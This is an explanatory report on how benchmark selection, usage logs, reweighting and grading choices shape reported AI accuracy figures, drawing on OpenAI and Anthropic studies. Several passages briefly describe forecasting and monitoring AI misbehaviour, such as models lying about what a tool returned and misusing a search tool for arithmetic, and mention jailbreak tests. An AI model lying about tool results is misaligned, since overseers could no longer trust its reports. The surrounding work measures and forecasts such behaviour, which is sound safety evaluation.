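Developers could test models on a random sample of their own traffic, but in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mostly reports results on conversations it picked because they were difficult. One group of tests, called Production Benchmarks, measures how often the model's responses stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, because models had nearly reached the top score on its earlier, standard tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, and it gives similar warnings about its tests for users under 18 and its simulated mental-health conversations.

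The card's test of factual errors uses the user-flagged conversations from the previous section. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Selecting flagged conversations raises the error rates and has two less obvious effects.

Users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks for a composer's birth year and believes the wrong answer has no reason to report it. The flagged set therefore probably contains too many errors that are easy to spot and too few of the kind that mislead people.

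The selection can also favour a new model over the one it replaces. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of the same 1,000 queries wrong, and 40 of those errors are on the same queries. Both models are 90% accurate. Users flag all of the old model's errors, and the developer turns those 100 queries into a test. If both models repeat their earlier answers, the old one fails all 100 and the new one fails 40. The new model appears to make 60% fewer errors, even though both make the same number over the full 1,000 queries.

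OpenAI acknowledges this effect in the same card when discussing a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore to be expected. The same reasoning applies to the flagged conversations, on which OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says only that these conversations came from users of its prior models, so we can't tell how many of the flagged answers were Sol's. Astra is probably more accurate, but the real difference may be smaller than the test result.

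### Whose queries the usage logs contain

A usage log has none of these selection rules. Each one does record a particular group of people using a particular product.

The largest published study of what people ask AI models is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities. It covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The team ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of conversations to measure use without exposing what individuals had written. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 1.5 million conversations and 700 million weekly users.

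Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations fell under three broad topics: practical guidance, seeking information, and writing. According to National Review's account of the study, writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. Such requests are hard to benchmark because each comes with its own document, and there are many good ways to improve it.

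The study leaves out business accounts and the many products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Its sample also skews young, with adults under 26 sending nearly half of all messages, according to Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*. The data end in July 2025, so the mix of messages has probably shifted since.

Anthropic publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to entries in O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used a 2025 release that covered more than four million prompts. Use was very concentrated, with the 100 most common tasks accounting for just over half of all prompts and the 500 most common for just under 80%. A list of job tasks is a poor fit for conversations unrelated to work, which may make up a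 large part of use. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), Somerstep, Guha and colleagues judged only 47.2% of English conversations from another log, WildChat, to be related to work.

Outside researchers often use *WildChat* because it is public. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. The most common countries were the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%), and about 53% of the exchanges were in English.

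Visitors didn't need an account. Zhao and colleagues think this anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration, and automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic. The researchers hosted the chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they also expect people in IT to be overrepresented. Links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums. People who were happy to pay for ChatGPT or sign up for it had little reason to use this chatbot instead, so the log contains few of them.

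LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log released by Zheng and colleagues, contains a million conversations from April to August 2023. It comes from the same website as Arena-Hard-200. Visitors there could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side, and Zheng and colleagues describe most of them as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Nearly half of the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model. Some groups of prompts followed the same template so closely that Zheng and colleagues suspect scripts submitted them in bulk.

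### Three logs under one set of labels

Logs are hard to compare when each research team sorts queries in its own way. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the ChatGPT study's definitions of 23 query types to LMSYS-Chat-1M and to a later, larger release of WildChat. The ChatGPT column below repeats the original study's figures, and the bottom row gives the total for the seven types not listed separately.

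| Type of query | ChatGPT | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific information | 18.3% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
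| Translation | 4.5% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Creating an image | 4.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Writing arguments or summaries | 3.6% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
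| Questions about the model itself | 0.4% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| All other types | 14.6% | 12.2% | 9.5% |

The mix of queries varies widely between logs. Programming is three times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in ChatGPT, and questions about the model itself are about twelve times as common, which is consistent with an audience of hobbyists trying out new models. Health and self-care queries are at least four times as common in ChatGPT as in either public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat. A researcher who weighted queries by their frequency in WildChat would give health and self-care a weight of about 1%.

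Across all 23 types, about 32% of queries would have to change type to turn ChatGPT's mix into that of either public log, and about 26% to turn one public log's mix into the other's. This share is the d in the previous section's limit on how much an accuracy figure can change. If a model's accuracy ranged from 60% on its worst type of query to 95% on its best, replacing ChatGPT's mix with WildChat's could change its overall accuracy by up to 11 points.

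The actual change would usually be smaller. For example, a model that is right on 70% of requests for specific information and 95% of everything else would score 90.4% on ChatGPT's mix, 91.6% on LMSYS-Chat-1M's and 92.8% on WildChat's. A 2.4-point difference could still reverse the order of two similar models.

Chang and colleagues treat the ChatGPT column as the best guide to real use, because the public logs come from open research sites rather than a finished product. That seems right for consumer chatbots in general, but less so for a programming assistant or a hospital's system. Some of the differences may also arise because LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023, when people were still finding out what chatbots could do.

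The measured mix of requests depends on how conversations are labelled as well as on which logs are used. Zhao and colleagues ran a different classifier on a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations and labelled 61.9% of the English ones as help with writing, including creative writing. In Chang and colleagues' version of WildChat, all the types that plainly involve writing (editing, personal writing, translation, arguments and summaries, and fiction) add up to about 35%. The two teams used different releases of the log, but most of the difference probably comes from how they defined "writing".

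The occupational studies also produced different results. Somerstep and colleagues matched WildChat conversations to O*NET tasks, much as Anthropic had done with its own traffic. Among occupations where AI use was common, the arts had the most weight in WildChat, while computing had the most in Anthropic's 2025 data.

### Benchmarks compared with use

Researchers have compared benchmarks with use in three ways. Miller and Tang started from the kinds of help people want. They took workplace tasks from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers, selected those where ChatGPT could halve the time needed, and sorted them into six capabilities. They then labeled each of the 100 most common tasks in Anthropic's data by hand with one or more of these capabilities, so the capabilities' shares add up to more than 100%.

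| Capability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Widely used benchmark found in 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | No |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Yes |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Yes |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | No |

Reviewing work was relevant to well over half of this use, yet it had no widely adopted benchmark of its own. The gap is probably narrower than this suggests, because one task counted as reviewing work was modifying existing software to correct errors, and coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench test whether models can fix bugs. The untested part of reviewing was more likely work outside programming, such as checking an email for tone. The two researchers also wrote an example prompt for each task themselves, so their labels depend on how they imagined people asking for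 help.

Miller and Tang judged SimpleQA the best match for information retrieval, partly because it uses short, direct questions, while most other tests use multiple choice. Its questions do resemble real ones in form. But Miller and Tang's criteria didn't include how often people ask such questions, so they didn't mark SimpleQA down for selecting questions that were hard for GPT-4.

Liu and colleagues looked in more detail at a single subject, climate change. They compared about 6,000 queries from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ClimateQ&A, a specialised chatbot used by members of the French public, with about 3,100 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that AI models generated from textbooks and experts checked in smaller part. A language model labelled each query by topic, by what the person wanted, and by the form of answer they expected. When a query had several labels, the researchers ranked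 them and gave the higher ones more weight (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three labels).

Fact lookups made up as much as 60% of the benchmark questions, roughly 40 points more than among users' questions. The share of atmospheric science questions was about 63 points higher in the benchmark. Users asked much more about climate policy and the switch to clean energy, which the benchmark hardly covered, and they more often wanted advice or help with writing. They mostly expected paragraphs or lists, while the benchmark questions required single values, brief statements or multiple-choice answers.

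The difference in topic could have caused the other differences, since a benchmark about atmospheric science might naturally contain more factual questions. To check, the researchers compared only the questions on atmospheric science, and the gaps in what people wanted and in the form of answer remained. A tester who corrected the topic proportions would still have the wrong mix of tasks within each topic.

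This evidence covers only one benchmark, built to test graduate-level science, so it can't show how far climate benchmarks in general differ from use. ClimateQ&A also supplied about half of the user queries, and people who choose a climate chatbot may ask different things from people who use a general one. But the mixes of climate topics in the three logs were very similar, with similarity scores between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. What people ask within one subject can therefore be similar across logs even when the logs differ in how often people want code or fiction.

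Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, avoided hand-made categories altogether. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Researchers can attach a short description to each feature, such as "Historical date and time period formatting", and treat it as a concept. When the model reads a benchmark question, some concepts become active and most don't. The coverage of a concept c in a benchmark is

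coverage of c = total activity of c over all questions ÷ average total activity per concept

The researchers first divide each question's activity by its length, so that long questions don't dominate. A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark, 3 is three times the average, and 0 means the concept never came up.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten common benchmarks. A few concepts, including discussions of English Premier League football, had very high coverage, and most had little. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts. That is reasonable for a narrow benchmark such as an arithmetic test, but all ten also missed the same 314 concepts, about 1% of the total. These included an assistant explaining why it needs more information, an assistant explaining its own limitations, and questions about complying with regulations. In separate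 tests, they found that the academic benchmark MMLU did not cover the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that SWE-bench had little on computer security.

The method finds omissions that nobody thought to look for. It compares benchmarks with the list of concepts inside a model and gives each concept the same importance, however many people ask about it, so it doesn't measure how far benchmarks are from actual use. It also can't detect a subject that the model has no feature for. A benchmark builder could use the method to find what a benchmark leaves out, but would need a usage log to decide how much each omission matters.

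### Counting conversations or counting people

Even with a complete log, what people ask most often depends on whether we count conversations or users. In WildChat, the most common task by conversation is writing stories, but Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues found in *Trust No Bot* (2024) that a small number of heavy users caused this.

GPT-4 labeled the tasks in two samples of English conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, story writing was the most common task. In a sample of 5,000 limited to one conversation per IP address, explanation was the most common, followed by information retrieval, writing code and editing text, while story writing ranked around fifth.

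The researchers had also removed conversations from the second sample that opened with the same 20 characters as another, which would eliminate many stories if people reused one opening prompt. Some of the drop may therefore come from removing repeats rather than from counting users evenly. Internet addresses also identify people only roughly, since a whole office can share one and a single user can have several. Still, WildChat has about five conversations per address on average, and a few people who write stories every day could easily produce more conversations than hundreds who came once with a question.

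The choice of unit also affects accuracy. Suppose nine people each send a model 10 factual questions and a tenth person sends it 110 programming queries. The model gets 80% of the factual questions right and 95% of the programming ones. If every query counts equally, its accuracy is 88.3%. If every person counts equally, it is 81.5%, because nine of the ten people see an accuracy of 80%. The first figure is the one to use for estimating how many wrong answers the product gives in a day, and the second for estimating what a typical user experiences.

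Usage can also be counted by conversation or by message. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange, and a few have more than ten, so counting messages gives more weight to topics people discuss at length. Published figures don't always distinguish between the two counts. Chang and colleagues label the 4.2% for programming in ChatGPT as a share of conversations, while National Review reports the same 4.2% as a share of messages. If programming conversations have more messages than others on average, at least one of these labels is wrong.

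## How is a usage-weighted figure obtained, and what does it hide?

A usage-weighted figure counts each kind of query in proportion to how often people send it. A developer can get one by grading a random sample of its own traffic. Someone without access to the traffic can reweight a benchmark's results to match the mix of queries in a usage log. Either figure should be closer to what users experience than a raw benchmark score, but choices about grading and weights can change it as much as a new model does.

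### Grading a sample of real traffic

The tester draws queries at random, has the model answer them, grades the answers and takes the average. A random sample contains each kind of query in about the right proportion, so the tester doesn't need weights or a list of categories.

OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that newer ones have long since replaced. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it describes taking prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and having a grader model with web access look for factual errors in the answers. A news article by Marina Lyubimova gives the results:

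| | False claims, as a share of claims | Responses with at least one major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives similar numbers. With search on, 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers were free of errors, which matches the 8.8% error rate in the table. For GPT-5.2, 93.9% were free of errors. The resulting error rate of 6.1% differs slightly from the table's 5.8%, perhaps because the two tests used different settings.

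OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.2 gave 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1. This holds only with search. Without it, the share of responses with errors fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of about 6%. As OpenAI noted in the original GPT-5 card, ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many queries from other companies' software don't use it. A business that built a product on GPT-5.2 without search should have expected about twice the advertised error rate, even if its customers asked the same things as ChatGPT users.

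The figures for GPT-5 Thinking are harder to explain. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported that 4.5% of the model's claims were false and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. The share of false claims had since fallen by three quarters, while the share of responses with a major error had risen by half. OpenAI offers only the general explanation that values for older models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly from those at launch.

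A modest update to the model would probably not have this effect. In August, the model made about one false claim for every three responses. If responses stayed the same length, a 1.1% error rate would mean about one for every twelve. The model would have had to stop making most of its errors while making major ones in more of its responses than before. OpenAI more likely changed the prompts, the way the grader split answers into claims, or the threshold for a major error. The December figures can still be compared with each other, because OpenAI presumably graded all three models the same way. But someone who compared GPT-5.2's 5.8% with GPT-5's original 4.8% would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

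OpenAI's later cards don't include an equivalent figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) both report factual errors on user-flagged conversations, as the Astra card does. In these conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but only 3% fewer of its responses contained an error, because it made more claims per response. If a model makes 23% fewer errors per claim but 26% more claims per response, each response will contain only about 3% fewer errors on average.

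### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before release, a new model has no traffic to sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's workaround in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. A grader model then checks the responses for problems. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

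The simulation forecast misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned, rather than accuracy, but the same sampling would work equally well for factual errors. The results support using representative queries. Where the rate of disallowed content, such as sexual or violent material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got 7 of 13 right, about what would be expected by chance.

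Predicting the rate itself was harder. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where a model opens its search tool just to do arithmetic. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. If they had reproduced the software perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

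OpenAI's published forecasts also changed when it revised the method. In April 2026 it estimated that GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 responses, before other safeguards. In July, with the revised method, it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the revised method, and it warns that the old and new estimates aren't comparable.

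These studies also covered only part of the traffic that OpenAI's models receive. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, the coding product Codex, queries from other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. They had good reasons, mostly privacy and technical limits, but the exclusions remove whole kinds of work. The sample omits a lawyer who uploads a contract and asks for the risky clauses, for example, and anyone who uses a temporary chat to ask about something embarrassing.

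### Grading without an answer key

Real traffic comes without reference answers, so the grader has to work out the right answer. Web search helps with public facts, but not with checking whether a summary of someone's meeting notes left out the most important decision.

The grader's mistakes matter most when the model makes few mistakes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and a grader catches 80% of false claims but wrongly flags 0.5% of true ones. The measured rate will be about 0.9%, and more than half of the flagged claims will be true. Even a model that made no false claims would have a measured rate of 0.5% with this grader. At such low rates, a further drop could come from a better model or from a more lenient grader.

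Users can't be relied on to determine which answers are correct either, since they miss some errors. If someone gets a confident wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together and says thanks, a system that scores answers by how satisfied the user seemed will count it as good.

Experts could grade the answers by hand, but nobody can afford to do this for 100,000 conversations. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method from 2023, combines many machine grades with a few human ones. The model's estimated accuracy is

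average machine grade on all answers + average of (human grade − machine grade) on a random subset

Say a grader model marks 100,000 answers and calls 92% right. Experts then mark 500 of them, chosen at random. They disagree with the grader on 7% of these, rejecting 5% that it accepted and accepting 2% that it rejected. The correction is −3 points, so the estimate is 89%, plus or minus 2.3 points. With the 500 expert grades alone, the margin would be 2.7 points, so the 99,500 extra machine grades reduced it only slightly. They help more if the grader is better. If it disagreed with the experts on only 2% of the answers, the margin would be about 1.2 points, less than half the margin from the expert grades alone.

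The correction removes the grader's average bias, even if the grader is poor, as long as the experts are right and the cases they check are chosen at random. OpenAI probably checked its GPT-5 grader on a subset full of doubtful cases. Such a subset gives the wrong correction for ordinary traffic unless the tester knows how the cases were chosen and adjusts for it.

### How often Claude succeeds

Factual accuracy is only part of what people want from a model. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often Anthropic's Claude does what the user asked. They sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer product, and a million exchanges from the API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. Both samples come from one week in November 2025, when most people were using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

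Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded. The researchers compared its verdicts with a person's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations where users had sent feedback, which gave the researchers permission to read the text. Claude's verdicts matched the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a detailed one. The researchers are confident that the measure is accurate in direction but don't treat its values as exact. People mostly send feedback about things they have noticed, so the researchers probably learned little from this check about failures that users miss.

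By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API exchanges. On Claude.ai, the rate was 78% for help with everyday personal matters and 61% for software development. The lower API rate may partly reflect how the data was collected. Each API record contains a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, while a Claude.ai conversation includes the user's follow-up messages and Claude's corrections.

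Success also fell as tasks got longer. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working without AI, and the researchers compared this with the success rate for each type of task. On the API, success dropped from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more. A fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and the line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours.

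METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, publishes a similar number called the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It measured a horizon of about two hours for Sonnet 4.5. So the same model had a horizon of 2, 3.5 or 19 hours, depending on whose tasks it did and how the testers judged the results.

METR gives every model a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, which the model must finish alone. Claude.ai users can split a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way. The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation from a nearly flat line. The average Claude.ai task was about three hours long and succeeded 67% of the time, so a line that reaches 50% at 19 hours falls by only about one percentage point per hour. If the true decline were two points per hour, the line would reach 50% at about 12 hours. Errors in Claude's estimates of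 task length would tend to flatten the line and increase the task length at which it reaches 50%.

### People bring the tasks they expect to work

The other large difference is that METR chooses its tasks, whereas Claude's users choose theirs. *New building blocks for understanding AI use* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the same study, notes that users bring tasks they are more confident will work. If people have learned that a model is bad at some kind of task, few of them will ask for it, so the model's failures on it will hardly affect the figure. The 67% success rate describes the tasks people bring and is probably too optimistic for the tasks they have learned to avoid.

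Users' choice of tasks also weakens the link between the figure and the model's ability. Suppose each task takes an hour by hand, while writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes. Trying the model saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in four. A user who wants to save time will therefore bring every task with a success chance above 25%. If those chances are spread evenly between 25% and 100%, the success rate will be 62.5%.

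When a better model raises the chance of success on some tasks from 10% to 40%, people start giving it those tasks. If the chances are again spread evenly above the threshold, the success rate is still 62.5%, even though the model now does work that nobody would have given it before, so the figure measures how much failure users will tolerate. Real users aren't this calculating, but Appel and colleagues say of their own data that a more capable model wouldn't necessarily score higher, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks.

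In the formula A(M, P) from the start of the report, the tester could hold the query mix P fixed while changing the model M. On live traffic, P depends partly on M. A better model may have the same success rate as a worse one because its users ask it harder queries.

The users' skill matters too. In its March 2026 Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, partly because they brought different tasks. The gap was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, and 4 points after also accounting for the choice of Claude model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

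People may get better at using Claude with practice, which is the explanation Anthropic finds intriguing. But people who had poor results are more likely to have left within six months, and those who left aren't in the data. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start. Under any of these explanations, a company whose staff are new to Claude should expect a somewhat lower success rate than the average, even for the same work. And if a surge of sign-ups cut experienced users' share of conversations from 60% to 40%, and their success rate was 5 points higher than that of new users, the overall rate would fall by one point without any change in the model.

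### Reweighting benchmark results

Someone without access to traffic can start from a benchmark that reports accuracy by category. Let a_k be the model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions in category k, and u_k the share of that category in a usage log. The reweighted figure is

A = Σ u_k · a_k

A usage-weighted figure is the weighted average from earlier in the report, except that the accuracies now come from one source and the shares from another. Pollsters do the same when they give each pensioner less weight because their sample has too many.

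Suppose the invented archive built a benchmark of 1,000 questions in its own proportions: 100 on everyday help, 200 on current facts and 700 on rare facts. Model A scores 55.8% on it. The invented chat app's queries are 80% everyday help, 18% current facts and 2% rare facts. The company behind the app can reweight the results to match that mix and get 95.4%, without writing or grading any new questions.

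Reweighting only works if the benchmark covers every category in the log. If the archive had left out everyday help, there would be no accuracy figure for 80% of the chat app's queries. Model A's results on the other two categories would contribute 17 points, so its usage-weighted accuracy could be anything from 17% to 97%. Dropping the missing category and rescaling the other weights to add up to 100% assumes that the model does equally well on the untested queries.

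Reweighting also requires the benchmark's questions in each category to resemble users' queries in that category. This requirement is less likely to be met in practice, because benchmark builders prefer questions that models get wrong. If the archive had kept only everyday questions that models fail half the time, model A might score 50% on them instead of 98%. The reweighted figure would then be 57%, which is 38 points too low even though the weights are exactly right. Finer categories help somewhat, but in the climate study described earlier, what users wanted still differed from what the benchmark tested within a single topic.

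The shares are also uncertain because they depend on how researchers define each category, as the two estimates for writing in WildChat showed. A tester who reweights needs to sort the benchmark and the log by the same definitions, preferably with the same classifier.

### What reweighting costs

Reweighting makes a benchmark less precise because the result depends heavily on a few questions. In the chat app's figure, each everyday question gets a weight of 0.80/100, or 0.8%, while each rare-fact question gets 0.02/700, or about 0.003%, so one everyday question counts as much as 280 rare-fact questions.

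Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted questions that would give the same precision. If n_k is the number of benchmark questions in category k, then

effective sample size = 1 ÷ Σ (u_k² / n_k)

For the chat app this is

1 ÷ (0.80²/100 + 0.18²/200 + 0.02²/700) ≈ 152

The 1,000 questions give a usage-weighted figure about as precise as 152 questions drawn from the chat app's own mix would. Nearly all of the lost precision comes from having only 100 everyday questions to represent 80% of the queries. Discarding 693 of the 700 rare-fact questions would lower this effective size only from 152 to 151, while adding 700 everyday questions would raise it to about 1,040.

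The formula is only a rule of thumb because it assumes that results vary equally within every category. Model A gets nearly all everyday questions right, so its score on them is quite precise even with only 100 questions. Its reweighted figure has a margin of about 2.3 points, the same as a random sample of around 310 queries from the app would give. If the company can collect and grade a random sample of 1,000 of its own queries, that would be better, because the margin would be 1.3 points and the result wouldn't depend on the benchmark's questions being like its own.

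### What should count equally?

Usage can be measured in several units, and the weights depend on which one a tester chooses. The previous section showed that counting people instead of queries can change which tasks look most common. A tester could also weight tasks by hours of work or by the harm a wrong answer would do.

Suppose the chat app's average user has a slightly more varied mix than its traffic as a whole, because a few heavy users send mostly emails to be rewritten. Suppose also that an everyday request replaces 5 minutes of work, a current fact 2 minutes and a rare fact an hour in a library. Finally, a wrong current fact (an exchange rate, say) does ten times as much harm as a bad email, and a wrong rare fact twice as much. The two models' figures are then:

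| What counts equally | Everyday help | Current facts | Rare facts | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each query | 80% | 18% | 2% | 95.4% | 93.0% |
| Each person | 76% | 20% | 4% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Each hour of work replaced | 72% | 6% | 22% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| Each unit of possible harm | 30% | 68% | 2% | 91.7% | 89.7% |

Model A is ahead in three of the four rows, and model B is ahead in the one an employer might care about most. All four rows are based on the same queries, sent by the same users in the same week.

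Each weighting suits a particular purpose. Weighting by queries shows how many wrong answers the company sends out each day, which is useful for planning customer support. Weighting by hours is useful for estimating how much work a model can take over. Anthropic uses a version of this to estimate how much of each occupation Claude can do, weighting Claude's success on each task by how often workers do the task and how long it takes them. Anthropic found data entry keyers and radiologists more affected by AI, and teachers and software developers less affected, than a simple count of the tasks in Claude.ai traffic would suggest.

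Weighting by harm is the most relevant method for safety and the hardest to apply. A log records how often people ask something but not how much harm a wrong answer would do, so someone has to decide, for example, that one wrong dose is as harmful as a thousand bad emails. Two reasonable people could choose weights that differ by a factor of ten. A tester who publishes a harm-weighted figure should also publish the weights, so that readers who disagree with them can recalculate it.

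The weighting can also be left unstated by accident. Anthropic's API exchanges succeeded 49% of the time on average, and their average length was 1.7 hours. But the fitted line for the API doesn't fall to 50% until 3.5 hours, so it is above 50% at 1.7 hours. An ordinary fitted line passes through the average of its data, so the line and the 49% must be based on different weightings. The line probably gives each type of task equal weight, however common it is, while the 49% gives each exchange equal weight. If so, Claude did worse on the API's common tasks than on rarer ones of similar length, and the 3.5-hour horizon is better than a typical API customer would have seen.

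Even choosing whether to count errors by claim or by response changes the weights. In OpenAI's chart of its August 2025 results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claims (12.7% false against 12.9%) but slightly worse by responses (22.0% with major errors against 20.6%). o3's responses contained more claims on average, so each had more chances to include a major error.

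### Rare queries and small groups

When each query counts equally, a rare kind of query can hardly affect the figure, whatever is at stake. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks about the dose of a medicine for a child, and a model gets half of these wrong. Fixing all of these errors would raise overall accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, too little to show up in any published figure. On a service that answers a billion queries a day, it would prevent 50,000 wrong answers about children's medicines daily.

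Even a random sample of 10,000 queries would contain only one about children's doses on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To measure accuracy on these queries to within 5 points, a tester would need nearly 400 of them, which means sampling about 4 million queries. Searching the log for questions about children's doses and grading those separately takes much less work. The tester then has to report a second figure, because averaging it into the first by usage would hide it again.

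The same applies to small groups of people. If 0.5% of queries are in a language where the model is 60% accurate instead of 95%, the gap lowers the overall figure by less than 0.2 points, but people who use that language get wrong answers eight times as often as everyone else.

Privacy rules can keep such groups out of published data. Appel and colleagues removed any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, and any group of similar requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a kind of request that makes up less than 0.05% of use therefore gets no entry of its own. These limits protect people who might be identifiable from an unusual request, which is a good reason to keep them. But they also prevent anyone outside the company from seeing how the model did on the children's doses.

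### How quickly the mix changes

A usage-weighted figure describes the period when the tester collected the queries. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to students' winter break in some countries and part to an influx of more casual users.

About 7% of conversations moved from one purpose to another. If success rates for coursework and personal use differed by 17 points, as those for software development and personal matters did in November, that shift would change the overall rate by about 1.2 points. This is much smaller than most differences between model generations, but large enough to confuse a comparison of two close versions. The school calendar may also lead a tester who samples every February to find a different rate from one who samples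 every July.

Queries can also move to a different product. Anthropic found that coding work was shifting from Claude.ai to the API, especially through Claude Code, its programming tool. In the November data, software development made up about 15% of Claude.ai conversations and had a below-average success rate. If all of those conversations had moved to the API and nothing else had changed, the success rate on Claude.ai would have risen from 67% to 68%. The API's rate might have risen or fallen, depending on whether the added work succeeded more or less often than the work already there.

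Running every new model on the same fixed sample of queries solves the comparison problem, since only the model changes. However, the sample slowly goes out of date as people's queries change. Testing both models on both the old and the new sample takes more work, but it lets the tester separate the change in queries from the change in performance, as in the earlier example of the updated model A.

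### Who can check the figure?

Outsiders can't reproduce a figure based on private conversations as they could a public benchmark result, because companies generally can't share the conversations. A reader of OpenAI's December 2025 card had no way to find out why GPT-5 Thinking's error rate had changed, and had to trust that the prompts were representative.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether a public chat log could stand in for the private one. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations and counted 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Both work at OpenAI, which let them compare the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

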